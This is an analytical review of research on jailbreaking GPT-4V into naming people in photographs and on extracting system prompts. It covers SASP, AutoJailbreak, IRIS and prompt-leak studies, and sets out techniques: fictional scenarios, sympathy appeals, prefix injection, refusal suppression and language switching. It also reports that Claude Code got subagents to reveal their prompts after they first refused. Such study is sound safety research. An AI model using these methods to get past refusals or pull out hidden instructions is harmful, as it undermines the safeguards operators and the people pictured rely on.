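Ranking the system prompt above user messages helps most when a user openly tries to override a rule. Some SASP jailbreaks instead presented a photograph of a real person as something the rules allowed the model to discuss. A model that gave its system prompt absolute priority could still fail, because the request would appear to comply with the rules. To resist such a jailbreak, the model also has to judge whether the user's description of the picture is true.

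## Later attacks, leaked prompts and identification tests, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, all five SASP researchers and Yue Huang of the University of Notre Dame published AutoJailbreak, another attack on GPT-4V's refusal to identify people in photos. They used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write the jailbreaks but did not give them a system prompt to work from. This comes close to the comparison that SASP lacked, since it shows how well elaborate jailbreaks work without the leaked text.

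### Naming people without the leaked prompt

For the first 1,200 jailbreaks, Wu and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 use hypothetical scenarios and appeals for sympathy, two techniques from the SASP paper. They then retested the 54 jailbreaks that had worked on their first test, 64 times each. Only 3 got the correct name more than 70% of the time, so a single success was a poor predictor of whether a jailbreak would work again.

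Those three became examples for the next stage. In the simpler version, the researchers showed the red-teaming model one strong jailbreak and asked for a stronger one. In the "weak-to-strong" version, they also showed it a short jailbreak that had mostly failed. They generated jailbreaks in rounds of 100, tested each on up to 16 photographs, and dropped any that got no correct name in the first five. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, chance of failing five times in a row, so this rule saved a lot of testing and rarely threw away a good one.

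The table gives the average recognition success rate (RSR) of the new jailbreaks, and the shares that did very well or failed completely.

| Red-teaming model | Examples shown | Average RSR | Jailbreaks with RSR above 70% | Jailbreaks with RSR of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Weak and strong | 20.0% | 8.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 | Strong only | 15.0% | 5.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Weak and strong | 9.7% | 3.5% | 77.8% |
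| GPT-3.5 | Strong only | 1.5% | 0% | 95.5% |

The paper's 95.3% attack success rate (ASR) is for the single best jailbreak, and would be consistent with 61 names in 64 trials. Picking the best of many jailbreaks tends to overstate its success rate. If ten jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 90%, the chance that at least one would succeed in 61 or more of 64 trials would be about two in three.

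A second test better reflects typical performance. The researchers picked 50 of their successful jailbreaks at random and tried them on photographs of 17 American and 17 Chinese celebrities. On average, GPT-4V named the Americans correctly 75% of the time and the Chinese celebrities 22% of the time. When it gave a name, it was right about 99% of the time for the Americans and 69% for the Chinese celebrities.

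Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects bias in GPT-4V's training data. Their procedure probably widened it, because they had developed the jailbreaks on American celebrities whom GPT-4V was already known to recognize. But that doesn't easily explain the differences between individuals. The same 50 jailbreaks identified Jackie Chan 90% of the time but never correctly named six of the other Chinese celebrities. These tests kept the requests the same and changed the faces, unlike the SASP tests, where accuracy fell when the researchers translated the request.

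Every jailbreak ended with prefix injection, refusal suppression and a limit on the length of the answer. For the Americans, these additions got a correct name 4% of the time when combined with only a direct question, and 75% of the time when they followed GPT-4's scenarios. The scenarios therefore accounted for most of the success, and GPT-4 could write them without having read the policy. The best scenario used the same type of fictional pretext as some of SASP's.

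This weakens the case that SASP's high success rates depended on the stolen prompt. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because AutoJailbreak's target probably lacked ChatGPT's written rule against naming people, and the researchers had learned from SASP which techniques to suggest.

### Rereading SASP's ablation

SASP's ablation found no working jailbreak without the system prompt, but the number of attempts was not reported. AutoJailbreak's success rate helps to interpret this result. If each attempt has probability *p* of working, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

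At AutoJailbreak's success rate of 4.5%, the chance that every attempt fails is about 40% for 20 attempts, 5% for 65 and 1% for 100. A hundred attempts would be 50 full runs of SASP's two-step loop. If the authors tried that many, their result is good evidence that the system prompt helped, but if they tried only ten or twenty, it is weak evidence.

The answer also depends on what counts as a working jailbreak. Only 3 of AutoJailbreak's first 1,200 jailbreaks (0.25%) were reliable. If the ablation counted only reliable jailbreaks, 100 attempts would all fail about 78% of the time even if the system prompt made no difference.

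All of this relies on a rate from a different experiment. The two papers used different versions of GPT-4V and different instructions for the red-teaming model, and SASP's ablation tested for inferences about sensitive traits instead of names. The true rate could have been lower than 4.5% because of ChatGPT's written rules, or higher because of feedback from refusals.

With the system prompt, SASP's success rate at the first step was 12%. Taken at face value, that is a little under three times AutoJailbreak's 4.5%, which would give an attacker a useful but hardly decisive advantage. Good examples seem to be at least as useful as the system prompt. When GPT-4 had seen a weak and a strong jailbreak, about 42% of the new jailbreaks it wrote got at least one correct name, though each had several chances.

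### Can a model attack itself better than another model can?

SASP also proposed that a model's understanding of its own safety training makes it a good attacker against itself. AutoJailbreak can't test this because GPT-4, which wrote better jailbreaks than GPT-3.5, was also the more capable model. GPT-3.5 still wrote some reliable ones, so the attacker doesn't have to be the same model as the target, although GPT-3.5 had GPT-4's successful jailbreaks to copy from.

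*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) presents IRIS, a text-only attack that uses one model as both attacker and target. IRIS succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4, 92% on GPT-4 Turbo and 94% on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, in fewer than seven queries each. It did much better than earlier automated attacks, but it also differed from them in how it revised prompts and strengthened the answers. Self-attack can therefore be very effective, but a different attacker model might have done just as well with the same procedure.

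In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, try to get the system prompts of its own subagents, the helper agents to which it assigns parts of a task. The subagents refused at first, then disclosed them when Claude Code varied its approach. But the study also reports success against all 41 commercial models it went on to test, from many different companies, so it gives no evidence that sharing an origin with the target helped.

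For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a fixed set of test jailbreaks from attacker models such as GPT-Red, which it had instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only those of one attacker. In another test, attackers get several tries, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is more realistic than measuring the success rate per attempt, because an attacker often needs only one working jailbreak.

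None of these results isolates the effect of self-knowledge. A fair test would have two models of similar ability each attack both itself and the other by the same method. If self-knowledge mattered, each would do better against itself.

### Can developers keep a system prompt secret?

SASP started with a stolen prompt, and later work suggests that stealing one is rarely hard. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They placed a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models available through the OpenRouter service and instructed each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then extracted the code from 296 of them, or 82%.

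Because the researchers had planted the code themselves, they knew when they had the real thing, which was not possible in the SASP study. Of the remaining 67 models, the researchers discarded 17 and had not finished with the other 50, so these models did not necessarily resist. But a model counted as leaking if it revealed the code even once, so the study does not measure how often a typical attempt succeeds.

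Of the 300 successful extractions, 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French. The 300 include four from models released later. The frequent switching doesn't contradict the poor results of SASP's translated jailbreaks, because an agent can choose whatever language works on a given model.

The 41 successes that Zheng and colleagues report are less convincing. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar text, without checking it against the real prompt. They reached the models through OpenRouter's API, where a developer normally supplies the system prompt, so it is unclear how much hidden text there was to find. A model that consistently described how it was trained to behave would also have counted as a success. In 26.8% of cases, the models named the wrong company as their developer, an error one would not expect in genuine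 instructions.

The method seems able to recover real text. For one Claude Code subagent, Zheng and colleagues compared their result with a prompt taken directly from the software and found a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. In controlled tests on four models with known prompts, they also measured how well instructions could protect the prompts. Telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, and describing common extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%.

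Training may work much better than adding instructions. In OpenAI's own tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time. But a developer choosing from hundreds of cheaper or older models cannot count on that. The security organization OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and Serpa and colleagues recommend enforcing important rules with ordinary software outside the model.

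### If the prompt is already public

Some companies now publish at least some of their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing those of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI published those of its chatbot Grok in 2025. For other products, hobbyists' collections of leaked prompts are easy to find on GitHub, so an attacker can often skip SASP's first stage.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a leaked system prompt is useful to an attacker because it reveals the exceptions to a model's rules. An attacker who learns that a model gives fuller answers in an educational setting can pretend to be in one. This is essentially SASP's idea, and the cartoon exception in ChatGPT's 2023 policy was a good example. But Zheng and colleagues' main experiments measured extraction, so they don't show how much more often such an attacker would succeed. Serpa and colleagues warn that leaking a secret code does not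 make a model vulnerable to jailbreaks for harmful content.

Companies also publish many of these exceptions themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, bans extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. Anyone can read that and invent a suitable context. The weakness is that the model often can't check whether the context is real, and hiding the rule only makes an attacker guess. AutoJailbreak's results suggest that guessing may not take long when a language model can produce a thousand attempts.

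Publishing a system prompt lets users see why a model refused something and lets outsiders point out bad rules. It also makes SASP's central claim easier to test, because researchers can give a red-teaming model the real prompt in half of the attempts and withhold it in the rest. A leak is harmful in itself if the prompt contains a password or database credentials, but the harm seems modest if the prompt only lists things the model should refuse.

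### OpenAI's tests of the refusal after 2023

OpenAI continued to train its models not to identify people. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, it reported perfect scores for both models and the earlier o1 on ordinary requests to name someone in a photograph. It also tested adversarial requests, which try to get around the refusal, on a scale where 1 means the model always refused.

| Model | Adversarial requests to identify people | Adversarial requests for ungrounded inferences |
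|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| o3 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The failure rate on identification fell from 23% for o1 to 5% for o3. The o3 model also did better than o1 on ungrounded inferences, such as guessing someone's job from a picture, but o4-mini did not.

These scores are more informative than the figure of more than 98% in the 2023 system card, because OpenAI reported adversarial requests separately. Even o1's 23% is far below SASP's 99%, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI did not describe the attacks or give the number of requests, and SASP's 99% came from jailbreaks already refined against GPT-4V. A fixed set of attacks written for older models could easily miss the ones that would work best on o3.

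A year later, the identification test was missing from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), whose table for image inputs covers hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI says it removed two other image tests, on illicit behavior and attack planning, because it measures those harms elsewhere, but it gives no such explanation for identification. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but the published results no longer show whether the progress from o1 to o3 continued.

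The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra uses the same family of image tests, introduced with ChatGPT Agent, and reports that the model generally improves on its predecessor. Its fixed set of jailbreaks covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. The change in emphasis is understandable because these risks are far more serious than naming a celebrity, but strong results on them may not carry over to a rule about faces.

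OpenAI's current position on naming public figures is less clear. Its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, as of September 2026, lists problems with medical scans, rotated pictures and small text, but does not mention identifying people. The omission could reflect a change of policy, a decision that the FAQ was the wrong place for the subject, or something else.

OpenAI revised its broader rules in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noted that the new one puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information as a reason for rules that users and developers cannot override. A stranger's name might well count as private, but it is hard to say the same of a film star's. OpenAI called the treatment of public figures an open question in 2023, and a general concern for privacy does not answer it.

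Other companies have made different choices about whether their models may identify people in photographs. By 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would name public figures on request. For an attacker who only wants to know which actor is in a photograph, switching to another model is easier than any jailbreak.

### Has anyone repeated SASP?

AutoJailbreak is the closest work to a replication of SASP. It used SASP's two main measures, ASR and RSR, and drew on the earlier paper to choose celebrities whom GPT-4V could recognize. It confirmed that jailbreaks written by a language model could make GPT-4V name people, often correctly.

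It is not an independent check, because all five SASP authors took part. It also did not repeat the extraction, the loop based on the stolen prompt or the ablation. No one can now rerun the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI has replaced both the model and its hidden instructions.
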